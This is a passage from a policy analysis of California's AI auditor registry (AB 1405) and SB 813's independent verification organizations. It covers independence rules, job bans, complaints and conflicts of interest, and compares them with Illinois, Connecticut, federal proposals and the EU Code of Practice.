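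The rule against self-review also conflicts slightly with the reporting rules. Where appropriate, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, and the same auditor may have to judge those measures a year later. Recommending "a second check on requests about toxins" probably doesn't count as designing the system, but writing a ten-page specification might.

### The separate route for accountants

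Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but they can follow their profession's rules instead of AB 1405's independence standards. Those rules are California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and standards for this kind of engagement. If they follow these rules and cover the required subjects, their reports also count as meeting AB 1405's detailed requirements.

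Accountants' rules on shareholdings and fees are much more specific than those in AB 1405, and accountants already have a regulator that can take away their licence. Their rules also require competence, but they weren't written with people who attack language models in mind, so clients should ask about the team's technical record, which the registry won't show.

Complaints about accountants can also go to the California Board of Accountancy. If the agency determines that a licensed accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the accountant and the board, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. Two public bodies may therefore examine the same conduct, and it is unclear from the text whether the agency could remove the accountant from the registry if the board took no action. The board opposed the bill and had warned about such overlapping responsibilities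 in comments on an earlier version.

### How the one-year job ban became a ban during the audit

The rules on employment were much stricter in the 2025 draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *AB 1405* (2025), its analysis for senators, that these rules were meant to prevent possible collusion. Several other rules changed in the same rewrite.

| | July 2025 draft | Law as signed |
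|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit, along with seeking or negotiating a job |
| Having worked there in the previous 12 months | Always a bar | A bar only if the job had a material connection with the subject of the audit |
| Financial interests | All banned, except payment for the audit | Banned if they could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
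| Disclosing the company's confidential information | Only with written consent or in listed cases | No rule, so the contract decides |

The draft would have made an evaluator wait a year after an audit before joining the developer she had audited. The law's ban ends with the audit, so an evaluator who finishes on Friday and is offered twice her salary on Saturday can start on Monday. She may have suspected for months that an offer would come, and the ban does nothing about that. Cornaggia and colleagues found that rating analysts favoured their future employers before they changed jobs, which is also when an auditor's hopes of a job can do the most damage.

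The longer ban would have considerably limited auditors' job options because the field is so small. An evaluator who had audited four of the six leading developers within a year could have taken a job at only two of them. Some good people might have refused to become auditors on those terms. The draft, unlike the final version, would also have overridden California's general rule against agreements that restrict people from changing jobs.

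The law is better than the draft in one respect, because it forbids job negotiations. Under the draft, an auditor could have negotiated throughout the audit as long as the new job began more than a year later. The law also clearly applies to individuals, whereas the draft addressed its ban to the "AI auditor", a term that usually means the organisation, so it was unclear whether the ban applied to each employee.

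One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. If the new rule had been in force, the assessment had been a covered audit, and the talks had taken place while the evaluator was working on it, they would have broken the rule even though METR disclosed them. For embedded assessors, the ban on job talks could last for years, since their work has no obvious end.

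Removing the confidentiality clause probably helps the public. Under the draft, a registered auditor would in most cases have needed a company's written consent to publish its confidential information. SecureBio and METR can now negotiate their own publication rights, although a less experienced auditor can still agree to a contract that gives up those rights.

### A sample registry entry

An entry for an invented company, Marlow Street Testing, might look like this in 2029:

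| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration number | 00127 |
| Business name | Marlow Street Testing, Inc. |
| Contact | An office address in Oakland, a telephone number and an email address |
| California laws | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Certifications and accreditations | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Description | "We test the safeguards of general-purpose AI models against expert attackers. Our staff have worked at leading AI companies." |
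| Standard operating procedure | Refers to ISO and US government standards. Claims to find 90% of planted weaknesses, on the basis of an internal trial. Four pages redacted as trade secrets. |
| State's notice | Registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the State of California |

The entry meets every requirement for registration, and it makes Marlow Street look experienced and well qualified. Now suppose the following facts are also true:

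- Marlow Street has three clients, and one developer supplies 55% of its income.
- Four of its 12 employees own shares or stock units in a developer.
- An investor in that developer also owns a fifth of Marlow Street.
- Its lead auditor left the developer 14 months ago.
- It sells monitoring software to two AI companies.
- Nobody outside the firm has ever repeated one of its tests.

AB 1405 doesn't require the registry entry to include any of this. Some of these ties might make a particular audit unlawful, but someone reading the registry wouldn't know enough to ask about them. Because the lead auditor left her former employer more than 12 months ago, she could audit it unless the agency decided that the general rule on ties still applied.

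The statement about ISO/IEC 17020 is also incomplete, since that standard covers both fully independent inspectors and those with ties to the industry. The draft would have required auditors to name their accrediting body and the types of AI system they were registering to audit. The law requires neither, so an expert in hiring software and an expert in viruses could have very similar entries unless they chose to state their specialties.

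### Complaints, investigations and removal

Anyone can use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor, whereas CREST accepts complaints only from clients and potential clients. An academic who found an error in an audit report could complain, as could a junior employee of the auditor. Auditors may not stop their staff from reporting suspected violations or punish them for doing so. These protections don't cover a developer's employees, so they would not have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after they spoke to outside evaluators.

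The agency may investigate a report but doesn't have to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice of the reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

Misconduct reports won't appear on the registry because they are not on the law's list of what the agency must publish. The agency must keep the reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and share them with other state agencies that need them for enforcement. A journalist could request the reports under the California Public Records Act, but that Act lets agencies withhold many files they compile for law enforcement or licensing investigations, so most reports will probably stay private.

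Keeping unproven complaints private protects strict auditors from retaliation, but it's harder to justify hiding the outcome once the agency has confirmed a violation. AB 1405 doesn't require the registry to show past violations or list removed auditors. If Marlow Street lost its registration for hiding a payment, its entry might disappear, just as it would if the firm had gone out of business.

### SB 813 and the designation of IVOs

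SB 813, the second California law, lets auditors apply for designation as an IVO. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria, the application requirements, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, their skill at assessing AI risks, how they manage conflicts of interest, and their independence from the companies they assess.

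An IVO may accept payment from a company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. AB 1405 has no such explicit ban on contingent fees. The market-rate clause allows payment but does not require it, so METR could continue to work without payment.

The agency will have trouble determining the market rate because so few prices are public. If a developer offered $2 million for an audit that usually cost $600,000, an outsider would need to know both figures to object. The agency could ask all applicants to disclose their fees in confidence, then publish typical ranges for each kind of work. The developer still chooses the independent verification organization (IVO) and pays it directly.

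Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods, and describes any changes in its governance or sources of funding that bear on its independence. Because the funding disclosure covers only changes, an IVO that got 60% of its income from one developer at designation, and still does a year later, may not have to report it.

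SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), but its early versions gave developers a strong reason to do so. If an approved private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing over harm would have had to prove otherwise. Under the law as signed, an audit under one of its identified standards is relevant to such a lawsuit but does not decide it.

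This weakens the demand for IVOs, but it also gives developers less reason to look for the most lenient verifier, the danger Scholl described. A judge can now ask how thorough the audit was, and a superficial audit may do little to help the developer in court.

### Whether a registry without standards breeds distrust

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that standards for AI audits should come before the registry proposed in AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told senators that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of inconsistent or doubtful quality and "breed distrust". The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) records that the Chamber and other business groups said the field lacked both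 accepted methods and enough qualified people. They wanted companies to gain experience with voluntary assessments first.

The argument depends on how people will interpret the registry. A buyer might see an official number in an advertisement and assume that the state has checked the auditor. If the auditor does a poor job and the product harms someone, the public might conclude that even good AI audits are worthless. A notice on the agency's website may not prevent this, because advertisements can show the number without the notice.

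Even well-informed supporters described the registry as more than a list. In its letter of support, Anthropic welcomed a step to "designate AI auditors" and create a group of "qualified organizations", but the registry does neither. If a leading AI developer can describe the registry this imprecisely, a hospital manager looking for an auditor might well do the same.

The business groups also called AB 1405 a mandatory auditing regime, though it requires no company to undergo an audit. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued more subtly in its letters that an auditing framework could commit the state to audits before lawmakers had decided which problems required them, and that the framework, together with another bill, AB 1018, would cut short the work on international standards. BSA's criticism of the timing is fair, although California had passed no general requirement for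 independent AI audits when it adopted AB 1405.

Supporters replied that the registry would regulate auditors who would be working anyway. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared AI audits to the audited accounts businesses rely on, and called the bill a good first step. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added in *AB 1405* (2025) that a market already existed, largely because New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. The committee agreed that AI auditing had no comprehensive standard, but pointed out that developers' tests of their own systems had none either. It hoped auditors would develop good methods through practice.

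The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented the two bills as a pair, in which the registry would check the auditors and a new state commission would publish the missing AI safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill still included the commission in June 2026. Lawmakers then removed the commission. The Government Operations Agency must now convene working groups to identify standards, and it must also publish criteria for IVOs.

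The Chamber is right about competence but largely wrong about independence. AB 1405's firm rules against self-review, job negotiations and serious conflicts of interest don't need to wait for agreement on how to measure deception in a language model, because an auditor who owns half of the company it audits is unsuitable whatever method it uses. On competence, however, the law cannot hold auditors to methods that don't exist, and it lets each auditor choose the standards for its own procedure. The draft would have required documents to support claims of accuracy, but the final version requires only a description of the basis for them.

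Voluntary assessments alone would not have solved this either. Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined omitted how the testers were selected or paid, although no law prohibited disclosing this.

California has a chance to meet the objection because the IVO criteria are due a year before the registry opens. Buyers may still confuse registered auditors with designated IVOs, since the same agency will deal with both. The agency will have checked the IVOs' methods, but nobody will have checked those of auditors who are only registered. Every registry entry should show prominently whether the auditor is also an IVO, and for which kinds of assessment.

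### Illinois, Connecticut and the federal proposals

Illinois's SB 315, unlike California law, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It also bars auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other.

A ban that covered only auditors' investments in developers would still let auditors assess developers that had invested in them. Anthropic, for example, took part in a funding round for Goodfire in 2025. Even if Goodfire's staff owned no Anthropic shares, they would be judging one of their own investors if they audited Anthropic. A ban on investments in both directions would prevent that audit while Anthropic kept its stake. The ban would have to exempt audit fees, or no auditor could be paid, so the developer would still have power over the auditor as a customer.

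Developers could use California's registry to find candidates for their Illinois audits, and SB 813 calls for the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable. A single audit might then satisfy several requirements, which would help because so few people can do the work. An auditor who also checks compliance with California law will need to register there from 2029.

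Connecticut has chosen to test state recognition of AI assessors through a pilot, which is cheaper than a full program. The pilot would be most informative if the state had a second team repeat some of the assessments, because only counting the participants would not show whether their reports were accurate.

Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reported in August that members of Congress and state legislators were proposing outside auditors for advanced AI. Dario Amodei proposed a federal law in November. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The voluntary White House accord does not create a register of qualified auditors.

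BSA would prefer a single national law. Without one, a tester that works for developers in several states might face multiple fees, sets of forms and different rules on former employees. Sen. Jerry McNerney disagreed about the timing, saying in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

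### External evaluators and expert advisers in the European Union

The European Union relies more on duties for developers than on a list of auditors. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

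Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models must have independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. They should not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer may not control their conclusions. The code sets no limit on the share of income a tester can earn from one developer before it counts as dependent, so it is unclear whether a tester that earns 40% of its income from one developer would qualify as independent.

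A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. A developer that finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

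The exception for a failed search is reasonable in a field with so few testers, but the developer decides who is qualified. It could describe the job so narrowly, or offer so little time, that nobody suitable applied. A public register of evaluators and their specialisms would make it easier to check a developer's claim that it found no one qualified. If the register listed six organisations that could test for biological risks and the developer had invited none of them, the regulator could ask why.

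The code also protects testers after a model's release. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, such as respecting users' data and the developer's policy for reporting flaws. That policy normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour outside researchers have requested, but they bind only companies that signed the code.

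The EU's most transparent conflict-of-interest rules apply to a different group, the scientific panel of independent experts that the AI Act set up to advise regulators and alert them to dangerous models. Members must be independent of AI developers and draw up a public declaration of interests, and the EU's AI Office must manage any conflicts. The European Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

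Anyone can therefore look up the interests of a professor who advises the Commission, but no equivalent public declaration exists for an evaluator whom a developer has chosen and paid, even though the evaluator usually has the stronger financial tie and sees the model first. The panel's declarations show that experts can declare their interests publicly even in a small field, and California could ask the same of its registered auditors before there is agreement on how to test models.
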